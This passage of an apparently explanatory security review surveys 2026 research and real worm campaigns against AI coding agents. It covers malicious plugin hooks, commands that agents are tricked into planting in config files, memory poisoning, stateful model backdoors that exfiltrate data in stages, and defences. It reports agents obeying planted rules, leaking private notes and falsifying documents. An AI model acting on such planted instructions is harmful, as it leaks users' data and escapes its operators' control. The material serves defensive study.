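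The three low persistence results may have different causes. On Claude Code, 10 of the 16 attacks started but only one finished, so something seems to have stopped most of those partway. On Codex CLI and OpenClaw, almost none started. The researchers did not switch individual restrictions on and off, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

In the privilege escalation cases, the hook's command changed configuration that the harness uses to enforce its own rules. These attacks succeeded in 87.5% of runs on Claude Code and in every run on Codex CLI and OpenClaw. These harnesses therefore did not keep hooks away from their configuration, and a responder who relied on the persistence figures might leave a weakened setting in place.

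*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about isolation because it compared results with each protection enabled and disabled. It gave agents 23 coding tasks in environments that also contained malicious material, and ran 2,500 trials on six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same model throughout. Restricting the files that an agent could read or write lowered the attack success rate by 48.1 percentage points without reducing the amount of legitimate work completed. Cutting off the network lowered attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered task completion by 24.5 percentage points because some tasks needed the network.

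These attacks mostly worked by misleading the model, so the figures do not apply directly to hooks. A sandbox around the agent's tools may not contain its hooks. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, command hooks run with the user's full permissions and can change or delete any file that the user can. According to GitHub's *Hooks reference*, policy hooks, which a company's administrators install for its Copilot command-line agent, always run on the host machine, even when the session is in a sandbox. Security teams therefore have to find out where each harness runs its hooks before relying on isolation to limit them.

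GitHub also protects these policy hooks with file permissions. On Linux and similar systems, the root account must own the files, and no other account may be able to write to them. Malware that runs as the developer cannot alter these files, but it could still add a hook to the developer's own settings, which load alongside the company's.

Many protections also do nothing until someone turns them on. Across 40 harnesses, Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 instances of a protection, 109 of which the user had to enable. For another 112 possible instances, the evidence was too thin or contradictory to tell. A company may therefore buy a harness with good isolation and run it with the isolation turned off.

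### A scanner test on 80 plugin bundles

Li and colleagues also tested whether scanners could recognise a malicious plugin from its files. They prepared 40 malicious bundles, one for each attack case, and 40 harmless bundles matched by category and event. They removed names and comments that revealed whether a bundle was malicious, but left the operations unchanged.

Microsoft Defender, used here as an ordinary antivirus scanner, flagged none of the malicious bundles. Semgrep, which searches code for suspicious patterns, flagged 19 using five general rules. HookPolicy, eight rules that the researchers wrote specifically for hooks, flagged 20. Together, the three flagged 21 bundles and missed 19.

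Semgrep and HookPolicy both detected the same 18 bundles, and the rules written for hooks found only two that the general rules had missed. This is rather discouraging for anyone hoping to fix the problem with a few hook-specific patterns. But eight rules are a modest attempt, and a team with more time and a larger collection of real plugins might do much better.

None of the scanners raised a false alarm on the 40 harmless bundles, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate extends to 8.8%. The harmless bundles were also synthetic and low-risk. Real plugins may have good reasons to read a credential or contact a server, and a strict rule would be most likely to flag those plugins by mistake.

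The test covered files before they ran. It did not include behavioural detectors, which might notice the process that a hook starts, or specialised commercial products for checking agent extensions. A clean antivirus scan is therefore poor evidence that a plugin is harmless, but the Defender result does not show how often a company's full EDR system would catch the same hook in use.

### The Cuckoo study and its seven checks

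Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cuckoo Attack*, a year before HookPry, that an attacker could get an agent to plant the command. They studied code editors with an agent built in or added as an extension. In their main example, a user asks the agent to install an MCP server from a repository that the attacker controls. The agent reads the installation instructions and edits a configuration file, as the user expects, but the edit also includes the attacker's command. The editor then runs that command each time it starts the server.

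The attacker needs the model to comply only once, when the agent edits the file. Switching to a more cautious model afterward would not remove the command. If the command downloads a malicious program, antivirus software may delete the program but leave the command, which downloads the program again at the next start.

The attack worked on eight of nine combinations of agent and editor, including GitHub Copilot in two editors, Cline, Windsurf, Trae and Zed. Liu and colleagues claim success on all nine in their abstract, but their detailed results show that Cursor did not run the command. They suspect that Cursor filtered the kind of command they used, and they expect the attack would still work there through other configuration files. They report only whether each combination was vulnerable, not how often the attack succeeded.

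From these tests they drew up seven checks that vendors can apply to their own products.

| What the vendor should check | What Liu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Whether the user can see the online material that the agent reads | Most products showed only a title and a shortened address |
| Whether the summary of planned work reveals the actual change | Some summaries named the file but not the new content |
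| Whether the product limits where the agent can edit files | Cline and Cursor could edit files outside the project; Copilot's limit depended on the editor |
| Whether file edits appear on screen as they happen | Some agents, such as Zed, did not show them by default |
| Whether edits wait for the user's confirmation | Some agents, such as Trae, applied edits before the user confirmed them |
| Whether the user can follow commands as they run | Most products ran commands faster than a developer could read them |
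| Whether the user must approve commands | Most products offered automatic approval |

The last check may matter most in practice. With automatic approval on, seven of the nine combinations showed the user no approval prompts while the agent planted the command. With it off, they showed between one and five, but not all of these concerned the malicious step. Cline could show four prompts, only one of which concerned the attack.

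Developers may keep automatic approval on even when they understand the danger. Liu and colleagues surveyed users of these editors (124 people according to the main text, 112 according to the appendix). Of the 64 who used automatic approval, 49 understood its risks, and 44 of those 49 said they would or might keep using it. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, automatic approval raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. In the comparison group, a second model reviewed each request, so review by a busy person could prevent fewer attacks.

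Microsoft and ByteDance, the maker of Trae, confirmed the flaw that Liu and colleagues reported. The researchers also proposed a new category of software weakness, which MITRE accepted for public review. Another researcher separately reported a related flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, which became public in August 2025 with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Cursor fixed the flaw.

### Fixes that ask about each hook

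Li and colleagues want harnesses to request approval for each new or changed hook, so that trusting a plugin no longer means trusting its next update. They also propose signatures that tie a plugin's manifest, the file that describes it, to the code the plugin runs. They recommend that hook processes have only the permissions they need and that harnesses keep a tool's original output when a hook changes it. The researchers had notified all the affected vendors and were waiting for their replies.

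In one variant of the 50-target test, a new hook could not inherit the approval that the user had given the plugin. Under that rule the harness never loaded the hook, so the attack's success rate fell from 92% to zero. The test did not measure how many users would approve an unfamiliar hook if the harness asked them, and the Cuckoo survey gives some reason to expect that many would.

Codex CLI already had a review of this kind by May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, even after a plugin is installed, Codex skips each of its hooks until the user has reviewed the hook's exact definition, and a changed definition requires a new review. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) dates this rule to version 0.129.0 and the full review screen at startup to version 0.131.0.

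This is hard to reconcile with HookPry, where hooks fired in 72.3% of Codex CLI runs. Li and colleagues do not state which versions they tested. They may have used an older version, or approved the hooks while setting up the experiment. The 65% success rate may therefore not apply to someone who uses a current version and rejects hooks they do not recognise.

The review covers the hook's definition but not the scripts or programs it refers to. The signatures that Li and colleagues propose could help if they also cover those files. The review also doesn't cover other startup features. Datadog found that a trusted project could make Codex start an MCP server, and so run the project's code, before the user typed a prompt. In Claude Code, a project's environment settings could make the harness run a program from the repository during normal startup. Neither attack used a hook, and neither needed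 a model response or command approval.

Claude Code does not have the same review for individual hooks, according to Datadog Security Labs. For hooks in settings files, it relies on the user's trust in the folder. According to Anthropic, a scripted session never shows the trust dialog and treats the folder as trusted. A repository's hooks can therefore run in a folder that nobody has approved. Administrators can close much of this gap with a setting that allows only hooks managed by the organisation. The setting also blocks hooks from plugins, unless the organisation has required the plugin.

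Folder trust is a fairly coarse control even where it works. Zhu and colleagues marked projects as untrusted on five harnesses. Gemini CLI would not start. The other four completed all the legitimate work, and the share of the attackers' intended effects that occurred fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

A June 2026 change to Claude Code addresses the kind of file edit that the Cuckoo study exploited, although the study did not include Claude Code. Version 2.1.160 prompts the user before the agent writes to certain files that can run code, such as shell startup files and build tool settings (Anthropic, 2026). The prompt appears even in a mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically, but not in the mode that bypasses permissions. It applies to the agent's own edits, so a hook that is already running could presumably change the same files without triggering it.

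Since version 2.1.296, Claude Code's debug log has recorded each command hook that finishes on the most common events, along with the command, the plugin it came from and the outcome. Investigators could use the log to identify a planted hook, but only for sessions that the user started with debug logging on.

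## Experiments with stored text that the model reads again

A planted sentence, unlike a planted hook, works only if an agent reads it, saves it, loads it in a later session and acts on it. Experiments published in 2026 measured each step, and the success rates vary widely.

Earlier attacks needed more access than those in most of the newer experiments, where the attacker only publishes text and waits for an agent to read it. According to *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026), AgentPoison (2024) assumed an attacker who could write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base, and MINJA (2025) assumed one who could send the agent requests.

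### How a saved note becomes an instruction

OpenClaw's memory and instruction files do not separate the user's own wishes from claims the agent copied from elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Ma, Lin and colleagues (*ZoneClaw*, 2026) put a harmless writing rule into memory that called for a short review of risks and assumptions in each document. They then gave the agent 30 tasks that did not ask for such a review.

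The agent added the review in 14 of the 30 tasks, and in none when the rule was absent from memory. It always left the review out when the user's request overruled the rule. A general policy in memory against unrequested additions reduced the count to four. So a sentence has some influence on the agent just by being in memory, and users can cancel that influence only if they foresee the unwanted behaviour.

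*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that openly tell the agent to remember something from attacks that plant a false fact or an invented record of a past success. Prompt injection filters look for commands, so they may miss a false fact. In tests on OpenClaw and Hermes, attacks succeeded about half the time on average. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit, though the same behavior makes memory useful.

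### A report template that copies private notes

*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each step looks routine. A project note tells the agent that release reports need a short diagnostic block. Later, a configuration file defines that block as text copied from a file of private notes. Neither entry does any harm yet, and many real projects have similar rules. When the user then asks for the release report, the agent follows these rules and copies the private notes into a shared document.

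Tan and colleagues use "last intervention point" to mean the last step at which a defence can still prevent the harm. In this example, it comes just before the agent writes to the shared document, because the user cannot undo the disclosure once somebody has read it. Blocking that write would leave both rules in place for the next release report. A defence could remove the rules earlier, when they enter the project files, but there would be no harmful action to detect yet.

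The ClawTrojan benchmark contains 339 attack samples of this general kind and 23 harmless or borderline controls. Each attack takes place over several steps in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, and ends with the agent disclosing private information, falsifying a document, departing from the user's task or changing something outside the file, such as a simulated outbox. With no defence, GPT-5.4 carried out 95.5% of the 919 malicious steps, and in 89.1% of the samples it carried out every malicious step.

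The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which plant an instruction in material that the agent reads during its current task. None of the 949 AgentDojo attacks or 240 InjecAgent cases succeeded.

### Why one model scored zero and 95.5%

The older attacks give the model a command from an unfamiliar source, and recent models often recognise the attack. In ClawTrojan, the attacker's rule may already be in a project file or in memory when the model reads it, and it resembles the other rules there. *ClawGuard* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in AgentDojo and InjecAgent without extra protection, while attacks through skill files and MCP tools remained highly effective. In the memory attacks by Ma and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did what the attacker wanted in 97 of 120 trials.

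The way Tan and colleagues built ClawTrojan also widens the gap. They ran each attack against GPT-5.4 and repaired it if it did not produce the intended result, so a high score against that model partly reflects this process. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not used in this validation and still carried out 88.0% of the malicious steps, which suggests that the repairs explain only a small part of the result. Each step also starts from a prepared copy of the workspace, so an agent could "complete" a chain without having planted the earlier text itself.

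The zero was also measured on a published set of attacks, and resisting those does not make a model immune to new ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reused AgentDojo's tasks with its own attack texts, and GPT-5.6-Luna, a later OpenAI model, followed these immediately in 21% to 25% of runs. The two results do not conflict, because both the models and the attacks differ.

Tan and colleagues' tests of defences on ClawTrojan are better evidence that checking each step separately fails than the contrast between benchmarks, which does not show this by itself. PromptShield classifies text as safe or suspicious, and MELON reruns a step with parts hidden to test whether outside content is driving the action. With these and two other defences of the same general type, between 88.7% and 94.3% of malicious steps still succeeded. With CaMeL, which also restricts how data may flow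 from one step to another, 74.3% succeeded. Tan and colleagues had to adapt some of these tools to a setting they were not designed for, so the exact ranking may be unfair. The release report example shows why such checks have difficulty. A check on the final write examines an agent filling in a template, and it cannot detect that anything is wrong without the template's history.

Huang and colleagues ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-Max and gave it documents containing a planted rule. The agent leaked private information in 6.4% of the sessions where it first read the rule, but in 70.0% of the later sessions that tested the stored rule. Someone who reviewed only the first session would usually have seen a correct answer to the user's question and no leak.

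### What happens to planted text as memory grows

Agents cannot fit everything they have read into the model's context, so they drop old text, condense it or retrieve only the entries that seem relevant. Any of these methods could remove a planted instruction by accident. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Zombie Agents*. They gave web-browsing agents a series of tasks that led to a malicious page, followed by 20 unrelated tasks, and counted how often the agents still obeyed the attacker. The agents ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, two small models that developers have since replaced.

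One type of memory kept only the most recent text. Newer text pushed out ordinary injected instructions, but the researchers' version lasted throughout the experiment because it sent the agent back to the attacker's page in each round to read the instruction again. Blocking that page would presumably have ended the cycle, so repeated visits to an unfamiliar site are a useful clue for investigators.

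The other type of memory stored entries in a database and retrieved the ones closest in meaning to the current task, so an entry from a shopping trip should not normally appear when the user books a flight. The researchers wrote their text to match many subjects, and about 23 of the 50 entries retrieved for a task were malicious. However, the database held 3,000 entries, and the researchers exposed the agent to their text over 300 rounds, which few attackers could count on doing.

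Condensing the agent's history before saving it made the attack much less successful. The attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the agent saved its raw history, about 12% when it saved a short reflection on each session, and between 3% and 15% when it saved refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues argue that condensing is not a valid defence because the remaining attacks can still run commands. That is fair, but reducing the success rate by at least four fifths is still worthwhile.

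*MemoryDojo* is more recent and more detailed. The researchers planted text in a single tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks in new sessions. They compared five memory systems, all with GPT-5.6-Luna. They also tried text that another model had revised repeatedly to suit each system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks where the attack worked | The same, with text tuned to the system | Later tasks where an attack worked after a long harmless history |
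|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, which probably explains why it more often failed to store the planted text. Graphiti nearly always stored the text but returned only facts about how things relate, and these often left out the instruction. When a system did retrieve the text, the agent acted on it in only about a quarter of cases, and in fewer with Mem0.

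For the last column, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Those runs also mixed several kinds of work, so the column can't be compared directly with the others. When the researchers compared them with runs that had the same mix of work but no earlier conversations, they found that the added history lowered the attack's success rate on every system. A busy agent with a long memory may therefore be safer than a new one, at least against a single planted text.

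A low success rate per task can still add up over many tasks. With Memora, the attack worked in only 5% of individual tasks but at least once in 45% of the long task sequences. Responders may therefore see an agent behave well in ten test tasks while the planted entry is still in its memory.

Deleting the original entry may not be enough either. When an agent acts on planted text, it may record what it did, and that record then contains the instruction too. With the tuned text, 37% to 63% of later sessions that retrieved any planted text retrieved at least one such record. A responder therefore has to search for both the original entry and everything the agent wrote after first reading it.

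These experiments all ran in specially built test environments. Huang and colleagues connected the actual OpenClaw and Claude Code harnesses to a simulated email account, calendar, document store and form. OpenClaw saved the planted rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In later sessions, the stored rule caused a leak in 55.5% of trials with OpenClaw and 81.7% with Claude Code. Plain text was much more likely to reach memory than text in an image or PDF, perhaps because the agent needs a tool to read those files and may treat the tool's output more cautiously. Both harnesses ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results are little evidence of how Claude Code behaves with the Claude models that most of its users have.

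### An altered model that keeps its progress in memory

An attacker who has altered the model itself can also make use of the agent's memory. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, trained models to carry out an attack in stages, using memory to record which stage they had reached. In the main test, the agent never had file access and network access in the same session. After a single trigger, it waited for a session with file access, copied the target information into memory, and sent it out once a later session had network access.

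The whole sequence ran correctly in 71.7% to 94.7% of trials across four models in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. In OpenClaw, it ran correctly in 85% of trials with each of two models. In LangChain trials without the trigger, the models attempted the final step less than 1% of the time. These were small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers controlled which tools each session offered.

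Shared memory connected the agent's sessions, which weakened the otherwise sensible precaution of allowing file access and network access only in separate sessions. Dai and colleagues suggest auditing how stored information influences later actions and isolating memory whenever sensitive tasks are isolated from each other. Clearing the memory would interrupt the attack by erasing the record of its current stage, but another trigger could restart it.

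### Telling the agent to be careful

The simplest defence is to add safety advice to the text the agent reads. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested several versions of this defence on a live OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and local files. They planted false information in memory, altered the files that describe the agent's identity and its owner, or installed malicious skills. They then asked the agent to do something that could lead to a leak, a financial loss or deleted data.

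Their strongest defence was GuardianClaw, a skill that gives the agent a checklist to work through before it acts. The checklist includes what the user intended and whether the action can be reversed. The table shows how often harmful actions still succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable of the four models they had tested.

| Defence | Nothing planted | Planted memory | Altered identity files | Malicious skill |
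|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules in an instruction file | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

GuardianClaw's 1.7% applies only when nobody has planted anything. It still did well against planted memory and altered identity files, and better than the defences written specifically for those files. It did poorly against malicious skills, partly because their scripts can run without the model reading the code. The agent rarely used the checklist unprompted, so the researchers had to load it at the start of each session.

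The researchers counted an action as harmful only if the agent took it without asking for confirmation, and they scored a request for confirmation as a successful defence. In real use, some people would approve the request out of habit, as the Cuckoo survey in the previous section suggests, so GuardianClaw would probably stop fewer attacks than the table implies.

Wang and colleagues also told the agent to protect its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval before changing them. On average across four models, this rule cut the share of planted changes that the agent accepted from 87.0% to 5.0%. But it also blocked nearly all the harmless updates. No model made more than 13.2% of them, whereas without the rule the agents made them all. An owner who answered the approval requests could presumably have let the harmless updates through, but would have had to read each request.

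In the experiment, the agent had little basis for telling the two kinds of update apart, because both came as similarly worded prompts and the planted ones were meant to look plausible. Huang and colleagues found a related limit in a safety prompt written to counter their own attack. It often stopped the agent from saving the planted rule but gave little protection once the rule was in memory.

### Keeping track of where text came from

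Tan and colleagues propose DASGuard, a defence that relies mainly on where the text came from. It examines each file change or tool call in three stages before it takes effect.

DASGuard first labels text from the user or the system as trusted, existing workspace text as clean unless it overlaps with something already flagged, and other text as untrusted. These labels carry over from one step to the next, so flagged text stays flagged when the agent copies it into another file.

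Second, DASGuard looks for passages that could control the agent's later behaviour, such as a standing rule or a change of policy. It identifies them using fixed rules, similarity to known examples and its own earlier findings. It also checks where the passage will be written, because a sentence that is harmless in a draft report may be dangerous in memory or in a skill's instructions.

Third, DASGuard allows the change if the user clearly authorised it. Otherwise it can remove the passage, mark it as quoted data or label it unverified, and then save the cleaned version. It blocks unauthorised changes to protected targets, and it never rewrites an external action such as sending a message. In the release report example, the aim would be to catch the rule about the diagnostic block when the agent first tries to save it as guidance.

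DASGuard reduced the share of malicious ClawTrojan steps that succeeded from 95.5% to 15.8%, and the share of samples in which every step succeeded from 89.1% to 5.9%. Most of this reduction depended on the source labels. Without them, the step success rate rose to 92.7%, close to the rate with no defence. Falsified documents were the hardest to stop, with a success rate of 29.0%. The 15.8% also excludes cases in which DASGuard stopped the main harm but left some unsafe text behind, which matter for persistence.

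However, DASGuard raised more false alarms, wrongly interfering with 13.0% of the harmless steps, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.4 alone. The 13.0% represents about 12 of 92 steps, all from the 23 control samples, so the true rate could be quite different. It might be lower in ordinary work, because some of the controls were borderline tasks chosen to look suspicious. Still, at a similar rate, a developer whose agent takes hundreds of steps a day could face dozens of interruptions.

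In the published timings, the average was 31.0 seconds with DASGuard and 43.0 seconds without it, probably because the defence ends some attacks early. A fair measure of how much DASGuard slows an agent down would compare the time taken on harmless work.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how four simpler memory defences affected ordinary conversations with no attacks. A model that screened each message before the agent saved anything from it blocked only 0.4% of messages. Another check, which judged memories as the agent retrieved them, rejected 2.2% of them, but the agent had to answer 14.9% of questions without at least one memory it had retrieved. A reviewer examined 50 of these rejections and found only two justified. Neither check measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers. Running all four defences together used 4.5% more tokens, the units of text that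 model providers charge for. These conversations contained few of the standing rules that fill a project workspace, so the low rates may not apply to coding agents.

Ma and colleagues take a different approach. Their system, also called ZoneClaw, lets the agent remember outside claims but stores them apart from the memory that guides its actions. One process reads outside content and records it, and another carries out tasks without seeing those records. A third process moves a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against the user's policy and what the agent already trusts. In the release report example, the agent could remember that a document contained a request for a diagnostic block without treating that request as a rule.

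The researchers tested ZoneClaw on OpenClaw with four recent models, using planted text that contained instructions to the agent, such as copying its emails to an extra address. The attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defence. With ZoneClaw, they succeeded in 6 of 480, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. In a separate test with only harmless information, ZoneClaw moved all three useful facts into trusted memory in each of 30 trials, which suggests that it does not simply reject everything from outside.

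ZoneClaw also withstood all 30 trials of two attacks designed with knowledge of how it works. Tan and colleagues have not yet run such a test on DASGuard. Both results come from the teams that built the defences. ZoneClaw's prototype separates its processes through instructions and tool permissions rather than through the operating system, so malware running as the user could presumably still edit the trusted files directly.

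Both defences act mainly on new text, so a team that installs one after an attack would still have to examine the existing memory and project files. Tan and colleagues leave recovery from already saved changes to future work.

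## Attacks found in the wild in 2026

From late April 2026, attackers planted hooks and instructions like those described above in real projects. They used worms, programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next. The best-documented ones are Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades. They resemble Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread in September and November 2025 through npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers publish packages. All of them mainly steal credentials, and changing an agent's settings gives them another chance to run.

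### SAP's packages in April

On 29 April, attackers published malicious versions of four npm packages that developers use to build software for SAP's business systems. According to Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), installing one of them ran a program that searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and login tokens, including any in the configuration files of AI tools. The program encrypted what it found and posted it to a public GitHub repository, usually in the victim's account.

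The attackers compromised three of the packages through SAP's release workflow, the automated process that builds and publishes new versions. According to SAP's statement, quoted by Phoenix Security, an intruder pushed changes that took over the workflow, which could publish without a person's approval. npm accepted releases from any workflow in that repository, so the attackers did not need to change the main branch. It remains unclear how they published the fourth package.

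The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026) reports that the worm differed from earlier Shai-Hulud waves partly in its use of agent and editor settings. It added two settings files to repositories. One contained a Claude Code hook that ran the malware at the start of each session. The other contained a task for the VS Code editor that ran the malware when someone opened the folder, with no AI agent involved.

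The analyses disagree about how many repositories received these files. The Hacker News and Phoenix Security report that the worm changed every repository it could write to with a stolen token. Wiz's *Supply Chain Campaign Targets SAP npm Packages with Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes a fallback in which malware on a build server changed only that server's repository, and only if it had found no personal GitHub token. The analyses may describe different parts of the same program. Responders should probably check every repository the victim could change.

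Phoenix Security reported more than 1,197 victims, but that figure comes from a search for public repositories that carried the worm's label and held stolen data. It is not a count of people or machines, because one account can hold many such repositories and the worm sometimes sent one victim's data through another victim's account. In a later update to the same article, Phoenix Security refers to 1,200 compromised packages, although the article identifies only four. On 30 April, Wiz found two more compromised packages: one for the customer service company Intercom, and Lightning, a Python library for training AI models.

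Wiz attributes the attack with high confidence to TeamPCP, a group behind several earlier thefts of developer credentials, because the malware encrypted stolen data with a public key the group had used before. Phoenix Security found similar techniques but did not think they proved a common author.

Both risks had been reported publicly before the attack, according to Phoenix Security. A bug report about Claude Code's hooks came 12 days before it, and Anthropic had not answered. Another, about VS Code's tasks, came 16 days before. Microsoft had closed that report because VS Code asks users whether they trust a folder, but Phoenix Security notes that this check does not cover later changes to a repository the user already trusts.

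### TanStack in May

On 11 May, the worm reached TanStack, a widely used set of libraries for web applications. TanStack's own *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The attackers exploited how the project's build system handled code proposed by outsiders. They poisoned the system's cached files, then took a short-lived publishing credential from a build machine's memory, without stealing any npm tokens.

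Published counts for this wave range from 42 packages to about 170 because the worm spread to other publishers. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, counts at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions as of 12 May, but warns that the totals varied by tracker and were still changing. They included packages from the model developer Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath. NewMaxx also reports that this version of the worm could keep running through code editors.

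*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) calls the worm the first documented npm malware with valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3. Provenance is a signed record of how a package was built. The record was valid because the attackers abused TanStack's real build process, so a company that installed only packages with valid provenance could still have installed the worm.

### Settings that stayed after the package was gone

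In the earlier waves, the worm infected developers when they installed a malicious package. Removing the malicious version from the registry stopped new infections from that source, although the stolen credentials still worked until someone revoked them. The 2026 worms also left a source of infection in victims' own repositories, which package registries do not control.

*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), an analysis for Pillar Security, describes how the worm spreads. A developer installs a malicious package, and the worm steals a GitHub token from the machine. It uses the token to list every repository the developer can change and adds its settings files to each one. When a colleague later downloads one of those repositories and opens it in an agent or editor, the malware runs with the colleague's permissions, steals another token and spreads to the repositories that token can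 reach. The colleague never installed the package, which may have been removed from the registry weeks earlier.

Fogel says the Claude Code hook runs without a prompt. That is true in folders the developer already trusts, which is often where a worm spreading through colleagues' accounts will arrive. Fogel argues that even in a new folder, developers accept the trust prompt by reflex if the code comes from their own company. Administrators routinely turn such prompts off on build servers.

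Fogel reports that Miasma, a later version of the worm, planted these settings within 49 seconds in five repositories belonging to the developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu. One of the repositories holds a table-display component that thousands of other projects depend on. The worm changed six files in each repository. One contained the malware, and the changes to the other five served only to start it.

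It is much less clear how many people were infected with a worm by opening a folder. Fogel's team read the malware's code but did not run it, and the changes to Florescu's repositories do not show that a second developer's machine was infected from them. The analyses show that the settings survive a package's removal, but they do not distinguish victims who opened a project from those who installed a package, so agent settings may have contributed a lot or a little to the spread.

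### Two attacks on one Microsoft project

Microsoft's durabletask project shows how an attacker's access can outlast a quick clean-up. Kurmi (2026) reconstructs two attacks on the project in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, an analysis for the build security company StepSecurity. On 19 May, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload three malicious versions of the project's Python package to PyPI, the public registry for Python. The malware ran when a program loaded the package. Kurmi records no planted agent settings in this attack. Microsoft confirmed the removal of all three versions within two hours of the first upload.

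On 1 June, the security companies Aikido and OX Security disclosed Miasma in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. The attackers had first taken over a Red Hat engineer's account, according to Zscaler (2026). Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) gives a figure of more than 90 package versions for this wave, and one package can have several versions. That figure comes from an analysis Microsoft's threat researchers published on 2 June.

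Three days later, the attackers used the same contributor account as in May to add five files to durabletask's source repository. They did not change the source code. Two files contained hooks that started the malware when a session began in Claude Code or Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A third contained an instruction for Cursor's agent to run the malware as part of setting up the project. The other two were a VS Code task and the malware itself. Wiz had already documented the worm's move into editor settings in April, although Zscaler's timeline places it at this point.

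Kurmi offers three explanations for the second use of the account. Microsoft or the contributor may not have replaced all the stolen credentials in May. The contributor may have opened an infected project and caught the worm again. Or the attackers may have used someone else's token and put the contributor's name on the change. Expert Insights reports that the software company Cloudsmith favours the first explanation. If that is right, the attackers kept access for 17 days after an incident Microsoft already knew about.

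Hours after the change, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. The claim that the worm infected 73 repositories comes from this count of disabled repositories, but Kurmi documents a malicious change in only one of them. Fogel describes all 73 as reached by the worm, and The Hacker News (2026) describes 73 compromised projects.

OpenSourceMalware, which first listed the 73 disabled repositories, considered the link to Miasma circumstantial at the time. Because the list includes documentation for Windows drivers and many sample projects, its analyst thought GitHub had chosen repositories by organisation and ownership. Kurmi found 16 similar Microsoft repositories still online and concluded that GitHub had chosen the 73 precisely. GitHub may have disabled the repositories that the stolen account could change, which would explain both observations, but this is a guess.

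Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content". It also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded content from them. According to The National CIO Review's *Microsoft Disables Dozens of GitHub Repos After Security Breach*, the company had not disclosed how many repositories the attack affected or how long the malicious content was present. The best-supported count is therefore one repository with planted settings and 73 that GitHub disabled. Kurmi puts the wider Miasma campaign at more than 113 infected repositories across dozens of accounts.

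The shutdown itself broke other companies' software deployments to Microsoft's cloud, because one of the disabled repositories held a tool that their build systems download each time they deploy.

### Hades and the deletion of files

On 7 June, attackers released 37 malicious versions of 19 Python packages, many of them for bioinformatics or machine learning, according to Halting Problems' *Hades Cluster PyPI Worm Abuses Python Startup Hooks* (2026). The attackers had gained publishing access to these legitimate packages. Their malware ran whenever Python started, even if the developer never used the infected package.

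Most analysts use the name Hades for this wave, but Zscaler also applies it to the May wave, and Fogel uses it for a campaign that includes the attack on Microsoft. Counts for "Hades" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks they cover. SecuriTricks' *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* (2026) gave 471 affected items on 9 June, but this was a running total across npm and PyPI, including 23 newly found PyPI packages. Corgea (2026) lists several of these packages whose names suggested MCP tools for well-known AI libraries, so the attackers were now aiming at people who build agents.

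The worm searched for the settings and instruction files of 14 AI agents and related tools, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cline. According to Fogel, such files run a command directly in Claude Code and VS Code, but in Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot and Aider they only contain instructions for the model to run it. The worm therefore used both routes described in the first section, but nobody has measured how often real users' agents followed the planted instructions. Some samples were built to make AI-based scanners refuse to analyse them.

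According to Fogel, Hades also installed two background services on the victim's machine. One contacted the attackers every hour for new instructions. The other kept checking the stolen GitHub token and deleted the user's home folder if GitHub rejected it, so revoking the token before removing this service could trigger the deletion. The service stayed active for roughly 72 hours.

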